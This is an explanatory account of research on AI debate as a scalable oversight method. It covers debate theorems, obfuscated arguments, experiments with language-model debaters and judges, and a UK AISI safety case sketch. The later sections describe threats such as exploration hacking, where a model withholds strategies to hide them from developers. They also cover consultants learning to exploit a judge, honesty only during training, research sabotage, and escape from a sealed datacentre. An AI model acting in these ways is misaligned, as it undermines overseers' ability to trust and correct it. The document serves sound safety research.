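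Irving expected a full solution to need both his own work and research on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to make a model report its reasons honestly. A model might have drawn its conclusion from 100 terabytes of text, so even an honest one would need some way to show a person the part that matters. Irving worked on this problem. He accepted that his methods might also speed up the development of dangerous systems, because getting more out of weak supervision makes AI more capable as well as easier to oversee.

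All of this work needed a lot of human judgement, which is slow and expensive. The team tried to use it more efficiently by estimating which questions would teach a model the most, but struggled to beat simpler methods. It also studied, in theory, how few human judgements a debate could need.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the example of a model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so a useful training signal has to cover every clause, but having experts read every draft in full would cost far too much. The follow-up post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws for the state legislature. He gained enormous power through a few well-placed phrases that the politicians who passed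 the laws did not notice. Debate would add an equally skilled lawyer to point out those phrases.

The theory represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. The debaters can consult it freely, because a capable model has already learned a lot about what people would say. When the judge consults it, a person has to answer, so the number of questions the judge asks measures how much human work each debate requires in training.

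Theorists already knew how a single powerful adviser could convince a weak judge that a long computation was correct. But those methods need an exact mathematical definition of every step, and their main theorems fail when some steps query a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that adding a second, competing debater makes efficient checking possible in such cases.

"Doubly-efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater have a limited amount of work to do. The judge asks people only a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is. The honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem directly, whereas in the 2018 theorem it might need exponentially more time than any real system has. In the new theorem, the honest debater also wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. Under its assumptions, the theorem proves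 the 2018 paper's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

### A 1,000-step computation with one wrong step

Suppose a client wants to know whether a contract with 1,000 clauses creates any obligation they did not agree to. The procedure is to read the clauses in order, ask whether each one creates such an obligation, and keep a running count of those that do. The contract is acceptable if the final count is zero. Clause 637 does create such an obligation, but Alice says the contract is acceptable and Bob disputes this.

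Alice writes out all 1,000 steps. She has to answer "no" at clause 637 to make the count end at zero. Bob goes through the clauses, predicts what a person would say about each, and points to step 637, where Alice's answer differs from his prediction. The judge has a person read that clause. The person says that it creates an obligation, so Alice loses.

One human judgement settles the dispute. If the contract were acceptable and Alice had answered every question correctly, any step Bob pointed to would pass. A million-step computation would give Alice and Bob a thousand times as much work, but the judge would still need only one human judgement.

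This version uses cross-examination, which lets the judge look up selected parts of what a debater has written instead of reading everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without cross-examination that repeatedly halves the computation, like the debate about prime numbers. In that debate, Alice states the count at each midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and after ten divisions only step 637 is left.

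In the halving version, the judge has to read the computation's entire memory at every division. This is harder when the memory holds a long draft or a large set of notes than when it holds one number. With cross-examination, the judge reads only the material relevant to the disputed step.

### When people disagree

Two people may give different answers about the same clause, so the oracle has to be able to answer at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions tell Alice to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. For each study, she predicts what share of people would call it flawed.

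The computation then needs a definite yes or no. Alice would always pick the convenient answer if she could choose it, so she and Bob draw it at random together. Each names a number between 0 and 1, using separate copies of the debaters so that neither sees the other's number first. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If Alice forecasts 75% and the numbers are 0.6 and 0.7, the sum is 1.3, which leaves 0.3. This is below 0.75, so the answer is "yes" and the study is left out. The result is fair as long as at least one of them picked at random.

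Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge the forecast. The judge then asks many people that one question. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to 75%; otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never challenges a forecast, the final answer stands.

An honest debater can no longer win every time, but the theorem guarantees that the judge accepts a correct claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can make the chance of error arbitrarily small.

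This result depends on a stability condition, because small errors in many forecasts can add up to a large final error. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if people answer "yes" to all 1,000 questions about it, and each question gets a "yes" 99.9% of the time. The plan then passes about 37% of the time. If Alice forecasts 99.95% instead, it passes about 61% of the time. Each of her forecasts is off by only 0.05 percentage points, which Bob and the judge would struggle to detect.

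Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If each forecast is off by at most some amount, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by at most K times that amount. In the plan example, K is at least several hundred. A computation that picked one of the 1,000 questions at random and returned its answer would have a K of about 1.

The table gives bounds for a computation of T steps that uses S units of memory and asks people questions of length l. O(T) means at most a fixed multiple of T when T is large, and O(1) means at most a fixed number.

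| Human answers | Cross-examination | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | No | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Always the same | Yes | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Vary at random | Yes | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, so the last version saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T, which is about 32 for 1,000 steps.

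The fixed number of judgements can also be very large. With K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol have the judge ask people about the disputed step roughly 20 million times, while asking them about every step of a 1,000-step computation would take only 1,000 questions. The proof only has to show that some fixed number is enough. A practical system could accept a much rougher check, but a laboratory cannot work out from the theorem how many raters it would need.

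The researchers also checked a slightly different version of the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, mainly to learn Lean. The check makes a mistake in the mathematics unlikely, but it is not evidence that real models and judges meet the theorem's conditions.

One such condition is that people may disagree at random, but whatever most of them would say is treated as correct. If most raters misread clause 637, Alice can exploit their mistake and Bob has no way to win. In their slides for the 2024 ICML machine learning conference, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this kind of bias, along with obfuscated arguments, as a problem for future work.

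*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) criticizes debate for assuming two equally able models, one of which is truthful, and develops ways to check a single model instead. The doubly-efficient theorem makes neither assumption. It allows the dishonest debater unlimited computing power, and it proves only that honesty would be a winning strategy, not that either model will be truthful. The objection is stronger for training, where self-play would have to find that strategy and the honest debater would have to be capable enough to carry it out.

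The theorem also affects the cost of using the model after training. In the 2018 proposal, a user could take the trained model's first answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would instead keep running the debate, without human judges, and trust Alice's answer only if Bob finds no flaw in it. A company would then pay for two models' work on every question.

### Arguments too long to write out

Alice could prove her case about the contract because she could write out every step in a form that people can check. The theorem covers only problems where this is possible. This restriction also avoids obfuscated arguments. Bob knows what a person would say about each step, so he can go through them all and find any flaw.

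Apart from the addition of human judgement, doubly-efficient debate therefore stays within the class MA, the limit Barnes and Christiano had described in 2020. Its advance is that the judge needs very little of the argument, because Bob finds the flaw and points the judge to it.

The 2024 post explains why this is not enough. A model may have learned shortcuts from its training data that let it solve a problem in a few steps that people cannot judge. In principle, one can always translate these into steps that people can judge, because both human judgement and the model's reasoning are computations. But the translation may be far too long for a debater to write out. 1,000 steps become a million if the length grows as the square of the original, and a thousand trillion if it grows as the fifth power.

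*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* therefore adds a second oracle, which represents what the debaters know and people do not. Either oracle can also answer "I don't know". A natural extension is to make the debate recursive. Alice writes a short argument using the model's shortcuts, and Bob picks one step. Alice then expands only that step into smaller ones that people can judge, Bob picks one of those, and the judge checks it. If each of 1,000 steps expands into another 1,000, Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million.

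Even with only two levels, this plan fails on an obfuscated argument. If Alice claims that each of many ranges contains no factor of a huge number, as in the RSA-2048 example, Bob cannot tell which step to expand. He would have to check them all, so the plan would save no work.

The post proposes that Bob could expose Alice by setting her a similar question whose answer he has secretly planted. In the factoring example, he multiplies two large primes and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If the copy claims to know that none of the ranges contains a factor, Bob can move the debate to that claim and win, since he chose the factors. This works in general only if Bob can produce such questions and Alice cannot distinguish them from real ones.

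Bob cannot plant a solution to every problem. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the question is whether some input scrambles to a given output, Bob can pick an input, scramble it and ask about the result, already knowing the answer. But in puzzles like those used in Bitcoin mining, the solver gets a random text and must find something to add so that the scrambled result meets a fixed target. Bob cannot plant a solution to such a puzzle, because finding one is as hard for him as for Alice.

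A reader of the post pointed out another difficulty. The copy of Alice could simply say "I don't know" whenever it saw a question from Bob. A reply conceded that this would count against Alice only if Bob's question were about as hard as hers, and that nobody knew a useful way to state that condition formally. It said that a different protocol with better properties was on its way. (Prover-estimator debate followed in 2025.)

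There was some reason to think the worst cases might be unusual. Another reply in the same discussion observed that weak versions of the problem are common, because a debater looking for the best answer often knows that more work would find a better one. In most such cases an opponent who does that extra work can win, but in factoring the opponent makes no useful progress until it finds a factor. It remained unclear how to recognise problems like factoring before trusting a debate about them.

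### Plans for training in 2024 and 2025

Irving left for the British government in April 2024, and DeepMind published its plans for debate that August. The company now called this kind of research amplified oversight, which aims to supervise a system as well as someone who fully understood why it gave its answer. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan listed amplified oversight as one of their team's three main priorities of the previous 18 months.

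They agreed with the post that doubly-efficient debate was incomplete because the honest debater's work depends on the length of the argument that people can judge. They wanted it to depend instead on the length of the shorter argument that an AI system can judge, and they expected a solution to affect which forms of debate they would test.

Until then, DeepMind's experiments had used existing models as debaters without training them to debate, and the results had been disappointing. Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments were quite good and the judge models were the weak point, so they were working on training the judges to be more like human ones. They then planned "to try finetuning the debaters using the debate protocol" and see whether this improved the results.

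This plan was for a research experiment and did not cover Gemini, Google's released model family. A sister team, Gemini Safety, handled safety training for current Gemini models. Shah and colleagues also warned that even perfect oversight during training might not be enough, because a model could behave differently in situations unlike those it had trained on.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) gave amplified oversight a central place. It described two defences against a model that knowingly acts against its developers' wishes. The first is to train the model well, which begins with better ways to judge its behaviour, such as debate. The second is to limit the damage if training fails, by monitoring the model and restricting what it can access.

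They called the approach exploratory, so it was not a commitment to train released models with debate. They also thought it plausible that very powerful AI would arrive by 2030, and preferred protections that developers could quickly add to existing training methods. They noted that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time. This is a reason to start testing debate in training before the theory is complete, but also to choose simpler methods if debate proves hard to add.

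Later in 2025, DeepMind researchers returned to the question of what to show a human rater, which had motivated GopherCite. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who checked facts in AI-written text with help from another AI system. According to Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, evidence found by the system helped the raters a lot, but also showing them details such as its reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and reduce their accuracy. This supports the decision to build GopherCite around quotations. It is less encouraging for debate, where the judge reads a lot of reasoning, unless the opponent's replies correct that excess trust.

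DeepMind continued to work on debate after Irving left. Jonah Brown-Cohen, the first author of the doubly-efficient paper, stayed and worked on prover-estimator debate. He and Zachary Kenton, who had led the 2024 experiments with language models, were core contributors to the 2025 plan. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar reported that most of the amplified oversight team's effort was going into debate experiments, though the team had not yet published them.

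## Tests with language models as debaters, 2023 to 2024

By 2023, language models could write arguments good enough to put before a judge, so researchers no longer needed people as debaters. Much of the new work came from New York University (NYU) and Anthropic. Samuel Bowman, who worked at both, was pursuing a joint research programme on debate.

### The NYU and Anthropic programme

NYU researchers had first tried debate in 2022, with people writing the arguments. Judges could skim a long story for 90 seconds and read one or two turns of argument about a question, but the arguments did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the debates were too short for debaters to worry about being caught in a lie, and that judges who could skim the story paid little attention to the debaters.

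Bowman and Tamera Lanham of Anthropic then wrote up a new plan that keeps the two debaters, the judge and the self-play of the 2018 proposal, but no longer narrows a dispute to one small point. The judge reads the whole exchange and can decline to pick a winner if neither side has made a complete case. This is meant to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments, because a debater who hides a flaw in a long argument should get a 50-50 verdict instead of a win.

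The drawback is that debate can no longer settle questions whose full justification is too long to read, and the ability to settle them was the main attraction of the 2018 theorem. In his December 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman said that a successful case would often be "pretty close to a proof". The method fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

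Amodei and Askell were at Anthropic by then, but the people running the experiments came largely from NYU and Anthropic's newer staff. The ideas seem to have reached Anthropic's experiments through the 2018 paper, later publications and Bowman's group at least as much as through researchers who changed employers.

### A story the judge cannot read

The NYU group gave debaters an advantage over the judge by letting only the debaters read the text. The texts were science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words from QuALITY, the group's own collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most people get the hard questions wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but readers with unlimited time get them right.

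The debaters can read the story. The judge sees only the question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong answer, and general knowledge is little help because the story is fiction. Debaters can quote short passages, and software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story. These quotations are the facts the judge can check. Without them, the dishonest debater could invent a different story.

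Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. A single adviser, the consultant, has to defend the wrong answer half the time. The judge knows this and can question the consultant. Consultancy is meant to represent the worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right and its evaluator can't tell whether it is right.

### Human debaters and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of NYU's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could end the session or accept a small penalty to continue. The researchers collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023.

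When people argued, judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies and revealed an average of 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 argued, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy, a difference that was not significant.

GPT-4 was a weak debater. It often reused quotations, and judges rated it much worse than people at answering its opponent's points. It was also worse than people at deceiving judges. When a dishonest consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time if the consultant was GPT-4 and 60% of the time if it was a person. Judges were right only 74% of the time when GPT-4 defended the right answer.

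Judges were therefore more accurate with better debaters and less accurate with better consultants. Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that debate would become more useful as models improved. But this trend comes from comparing only two kinds of debater, and the team added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the study, so the conditions also differed in who took part and when.

Michael and colleagues did not find that obfuscated arguments were a significant problem. This is weak evidence about the danger Barnes and Christiano had described, because a few quotations from a short story could often settle a question. The team also acknowledged that their debaters might have missed some dishonest strategies. Judges of human debates were right only 88% of the time even when they were most confident.

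### More persuasive debaters

A few months later, debates between models did help judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The study used the same kind of hidden story, and its debates lasted three rounds. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. This approximates the effect of training a debater to win, without changing the model.

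| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. The team selected its 21 human judges from 30 recruits after a training phase. Bowman was a co-author, as were Ansh Radhakrishnan and Ethan Perez of Anthropic.

Khan and colleagues also ranked 20 debaters, built from four models, by how often they won. Each was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more skilled debaters. Judges were more accurate when two copies of a stronger debater argued, but less accurate with stronger consultants, because optimising consultants for persuasion helped them most when they were wrong. These results support the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although Khan and colleagues called them only weak evidence about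 optimal play.

Other results cast doubt on how much the exchange of arguments contributed. Model judges did better when they saw only the quotations than when they also saw the arguments. Further rounds didn't help them, and GPT-3.5 became less accurate after the second round. Human judges who could ask questions during a debate, as Irving had come to think they should, were no more accurate than those who only read the finished transcript. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having an advocate for each answer look for evidence, which requires no rebuttal.

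### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Khan's judges reached 88% accuracy, close to the 90% that OpenAI's team had required of its own judges, but on an easier test. Khan's judges lacked facts, and software verified the ones they received. OpenAI's judges had all the facts of a physics puzzle but did not understand them well enough to draw the right conclusion.

Outperforming consultancy is even weaker evidence, because judges can still reach many wrong verdicts. Khan's model judges were 22 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but they still chose the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. If debate supplied the training reward, those wrong verdicts would reward the debater defending the false answer. Random mistakes might average out over many debates, but a model can learn to exploit the kinds of mistake a judge makes repeatedly.

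The comparison also handicaps the consultant by assigning it the wrong answer half of the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a consultant that defends the answer it would have chosen itself. On reading tasks, this consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who simply believed it would have been right just as often, compared with half of the time in ordinary consultancy.

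When the models chose their own answers, judges on the reading tasks were more accurate with consultancy than with debate. But they mostly accepted whatever the consultant said, including its mistakes. In debate, they were somewhat less likely to accept a right answer and much more likely to reject a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues considered this an advantage for training, since a judge that accepts a model's mistakes will reinforce them.

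### When the judge can see everything

Kenton's team at Google DeepMind tested whether debate also helps a judge who is less capable than the debaters but has the same information. The team used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and the judge always chose between two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and four models served as judges.

Three of the tasks hid a text from the judge:

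- QuALITY, with its long stories.
- BoolQ, with yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Models may know many of the answers already.
- A version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts. The debaters could read an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw:

- GPQA without the explanation.
- MMLU, with school and college examination questions.
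- TruthfulQA, with questions that invite common misconceptions.
- PrOntoQA, with artificial logic exercises in which one chain of reasoning is wrong.
- GSM8KQA, with two short programs for solving a school mathematics problem, only one of which gives the right result.

The ninth, MMMU, combined college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

Debate beat consultancy on the reading tasks and on the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. It also beat consultancy on MMMU, though the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether that difference was statistically significant. The table compares debate with simply asking the judge the question.

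| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

Kenton and colleagues thought the two middle rows were the most informative. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from. The middle rows show little or no benefit from debate once the judge has all the information. Even on the reading tasks, every judge did better when it could simply read the text.

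Debate helps less when no text is hidden from the judge, because the judge has less to gain. A judge who knows nothing about a story is close to guessing, and one genuine quotation can be enough to point to the right answer. When nothing is hidden, the judge may already be able to solve the problem, and the debaters can add only reasoning. The judge has to evaluate that reasoning with the same limited ability that made the question hard, and may abandon a right answer after reading a persuasive argument for a wrong one.

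The team read 24 failed debates, 12 of them on logic exercises. In 11 of those 12, the judge made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use the objection. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that their human judges most often went wrong because the honest debater had argued badly or chosen poor quotations. A better debater could fix those failures, but would help less when the judge can't follow a correct objection.

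Kenton and colleagues thought models might be bad at judging because their training had mostly taught them to answer questions directly. There was some evidence that debate could work even when no information was hidden from the judge. Researchers at Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 could supervise debaters at GPT-4's level on multiple-choice knowledge questions, though Julian Michael, who led the NYU study, called these results very preliminary.

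### Training models to win

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to debate, but Anthropic had tried such training in 2023. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes experiments with Claude 2 on QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. Earlier models at Anthropic had failed to respond to their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The more strongly the judge preferred a debater's answer to the alternative, the higher that debater's reward. In the main experiment, the judge was also trained, using the correct answers.

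The debaters learned to win more often, and the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% on 500 questions it had not trained on. A second judge that trained without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. In his 2023 talk, Bowman presented the rise as an encouraging sign.

The three accuracy figures in the update are for different versions of the judge, each averaged over weaker and stronger debaters. The improvement is therefore evidence for training the judge, but provides little evidence about training the debaters. When Radhakrishnan compared debaters of different strengths, he found no strong effect on accuracy. He thought this was probably because the models of the time had limited ability. Researchers at NYU later cited the work as failing to show that debate training significantly improves judgement.

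Arnesen, Rein and Michael got a clearer result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They first trained a version of GPT-4-Turbo to judge debates, using human verdicts from the two earlier studies with hidden stories. They then kept this judge fixed while training a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to debate.

The small model began by imitating existing debates. It then practised against itself, writing two alternative speeches at each of its turns. The researchers played out the debate from both and gave each speech a score r, the judge's average final confidence in the speaker's answer. The model learned to prefer speech 1 to speech 2 with probability

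P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If the judge is 70% confident after the first speech and 50% confident after the second, P is about 80%. Standard direct preference optimization uses only which speech was better, while this version also uses how much better it was.

After training, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with these debaters than with debaters trained only by imitation. Nobody had told the debaters which answers were correct or rewarded them for making the judge more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar improvement.

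The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. The trained consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98% of the quoted text in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o, but this was much less true of consultants. The consultants seem to have learned what persuaded one particular judge, a mild form of judge hacking, and having an opponent may have discouraged the debaters from doing the same.

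Arnesen and colleagues then made consultancy harder to beat, in order to find out which part of debate was helping. The accuracies are averages over all stages of training:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who may be defending either answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate transcripts whose scores are averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, in the same transcript | 75% |
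| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first row and the last come from the judge hearing a case for each answer and being able to compare them. Debate's other distinguishing features, including the chance to reply, account for at most two. Debates with one turn, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as debates with two. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdict, although in the 2018 theory, rebuttal is why honesty should win.

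### From better judges to better models

As Julian Michael pointed out in a late 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, nobody had yet shown that training with debate makes a model's own answers more accurate. In these training experiments, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so they measured the judge's accuracy instead. Michael added that it was unclear how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that pushes a model in the right direction. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* returned to this use of judges in 2026.

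The researchers still wanted to move towards training models through debate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had proposed debate as an addition or alternative to RLHF once models could argue well. Skilled people would judge debates on many subjects, an AI judge would learn from their verdicts, and the debaters would train against that judge while people kept checking its decisions. Khan and colleagues thought their results provided a basis for research on such training. Kenton and colleagues were more cautious. They called their findings weakly promising and said training was the necessary next test.

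In 2023, Bowman told an audience that he wanted to use debate as a last resort for checking whether a system was safe or whether other methods of making models truthful had worked. He did not expect to release it widely as a product. These checks might need only a small group of highly trained judges, which would reduce the risk that debaters exploit ordinary people's blind spots.

Training a released model would take much more work. Michael said in his talk that current models were still not very good at debating or judging, so a competitive system would probably need a lot of human feedback and about as much investment as companies already put into RLHF. He thought organizations with large amounts of computing power and many human evaluators were best placed to try it.

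## The UK AI Security Institute takes up debate, 2024 to 2026

### Why Irving left DeepMind

In April 2024 Irving left DeepMind for the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. (The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it is usually called UK AISI.) It was his first government job, and he gave two main reasons for taking it. The first was that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. He thought many safety methods could work in principle, but each still had major conceptual or experimental problems, many of them known for years, that had to be solved before anyone could rely on it. The second was that governments could bring the risks into the open and make it easier for companies to agree to be cautious.

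Irving also expected to achieve more at the institute than on a laboratory's safety team, because very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. All but one of the many people he asked for advice agreed. The move was a personal relief too, because safety work inside a laboratory also speeds up AI progress. He thought the arguments for doing that work anyway were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

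None of these reasons was a finding about debate, and he soon made debate the first project of a new team. But he was the method's most persistent advocate, and he had moved from a company that trains and releases models to an institute that doesn't.

### Safety cases and the alignment team

When Irving arrived, the institute mostly tested models for dangerous abilities and checked how well their safeguards worked. He spent most of his time on safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers in safety-critical industries write to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The institute's early safety case sketches covered models too weak to do serious harm, and models that might try to do harm but that their developers could contain. For a model that is both dangerous and hard to contain, a developer needs an alignment safety case, an argument that the model won't try to do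 harm.

Benjamin Hilton, Jacob Pfau, Marie Buhl and Irving published the alignment team's agenda in May 2025. Their method was to write a safety case as if the research had already succeeded, see which parts lacked evidence, and ask specialists who might never have worked on AI safety to fill those gaps. Pfau (2025) had presented the approach a few weeks earlier in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, using debate as his example.

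The team began with honesty because a deceptive system could hide what its supervisors most needed to know, while people could ask an honest one whether a plan would cause harm. Honesty is also easier to define than most other goals. The focus on honesty made debate a natural first method. The team wanted what it called an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that training will produce an honest system given enough computing power, time and good human judgement. It thought that tests of today's models might reveal too little about stronger ones, and that a complete formal proof of a model's behaviour was probably out of reach.

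The team could prove theorems, run experiments with people and existing models, and pay other researchers. It could not train a frontier model by debate and see whether the model became more honest, since only the companies that build such models can do that. The experiments UK AISI listed in the agenda are therefore modest. They include trying debate protocols on people or current models, and building a dataset to find out whether obfuscated arguments turn up in debates between AI systems. One reader of the agenda did not expect debate to succeed, but was glad it led to problems worth solving anyway. Someone replied, agreeing that some of the results should be useful even without debate.

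### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out the argument for one imagined use, in which an AI company has a slightly superhuman model that does AI research. One copy answers the staff's questions but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a research question, it works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks, and it sends back a paper. The staff then reset the datacentre. The sketch deals mainly with this second copy, and the main danger is that it will sabotage the research by sending back false results.

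The company trains the model with prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Irving and others were about to publish to address obfuscated arguments. The safety case rests on four claims: the model has become good at debate, being good at debate means being mostly honest, the model stays honest in use, and this use can tolerate some errors.

### Getting good at the game

The first claim requires training to bring the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by switching to any other strategy. The company would need a proof that models of realistic size can play this well, and signs that further training no longer helps much. It would also need evidence that training had not got stuck on mediocre play. Buhl and colleagues could offer only weak support for this. Computers can quickly solve related games that are small enough to list every strategy in a table, but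 a debate in natural language is far too large for that.

Their greatest worry was exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. A debater could withhold a type of objection that would expose a certain kind of lie, to hide it from its developers. Training would then never reward that objection, and the debater's progress would level off just as if it had reached its best play.

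The safety case therefore assumes an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding much back. Buhl and colleagues admitted they didn't know how to get a robust guarantee and called this a major gap. They described their belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle as "mostly a hunch" and left the space for evidence blank.

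They still preferred this problem to detecting scheming, which is hard to define. If the reward is trustworthy, developers only have to find out whether the model could get much more reward than it does, not what its goals are.

### From good play to correct answers

The second claim is that debaters who play well rarely give wrong answers. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, a stricter standard than not lying. Nobody can check this claim directly on questions that people can't answer, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure called M, in which every possible argument and counterargument is written out and a human judges the end of every branch. M would be impractical to run. The company has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

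The first part needs a proof, and obfuscated arguments are the main threat to it. M checks every branch of an argument, so it would find the flaw in an obfuscated one, but a debate might miss it. Buhl and colleagues were optimistic that prover-estimator debate would solve this problem for stable questions, where small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. The protocol returns no answer on an unstable question. This is safe, but a company would gain little from the protocol if most of its research questions were unstable.

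M could also be wrong. An experienced researcher's sense of which project is promising may be correct even though no argument can capture it. A debater might also change the meaning of a word between branches. OpenAI's team designed cross-examination to stop this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Buhl and colleagues hoped that someone could combine the two.

The judges are another difficulty, because their consistent mistakes won't average out during training. The company could test them with debates on mathematical questions with known answers, though judges who do well on those may do worse on questions nobody can check. The company would also need evidence that the model imitating the judges wasn't misreporting human opinion to help the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

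### Honesty in use

A model that was honest in training may meet unfamiliar tasks once deployed, or may have been honest only because it knew it was in training. The sketch addresses both possibilities by continuing to train the model during deployment. A debate evaluates every action the model takes, and the company retrains it after every k actions, so the model always has the same incentive to be honest.

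The evidence for this third claim is mostly practical. The company has to retrain often enough and keep every copy up to date. But retraining happens after a mistake, so it can't help if one mistake is enough to cause a disaster. For such high-stakes uses, Buhl and colleagues had only early ideas, such as debating many possible actions before the agent takes one.

### How many errors the use can tolerate

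The fourth claim is that the remaining errors can't add up to something unacceptable. The sketch borrows a bound from Christiano's 2021 work on low-stakes settings. Let ρ be the most damage that one decision can do and T the number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most about ρk√T. If training leaves the model wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, the bound becomes roughly

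ρk√T + ρε′T

If k is 10 and the error rate is 1%, both terms equal 10,000ρ after a million decisions (ignoring constants). After that the second term is larger, because retraining can't remove errors the debates don't catch.

Buhl and colleagues identified three ways the agent could do harm. It could produce a false paper, hide malicious code in its output or escape from the datacentre. They worked through only the first. The company has to estimate Z, the minimum number of bad actions needed for successful sabotage, and show that the agent won't take that many in one run. The sketch cautiously treats every error as the worst one possible. An agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% makes ten errors on average, which looks safe if Z is 50.

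However, errors can be concentrated in a few runs without changing the average. An agent that made no errors in 99 runs and 1,000 in the hundredth would also have an error rate of 0.1%. In its agenda, the team acknowledged that the worst case is a model that can choose when to fail. Buhl and colleagues added that separate runs might find ways to coordinate despite the resets, that slightly misleading papers could do harm over a long period, and that further training might make the agent capable of sabotage in fewer steps.

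As a last defence, a checker model holds n debates about the finished paper, and the company uses the paper only if it passes them all. If each debate had an independent 20% chance of missing a flaw, all ten out of ten debates would miss it about once in ten million papers, but running ten is no better than running one if they all miss the flaw for the same reason.

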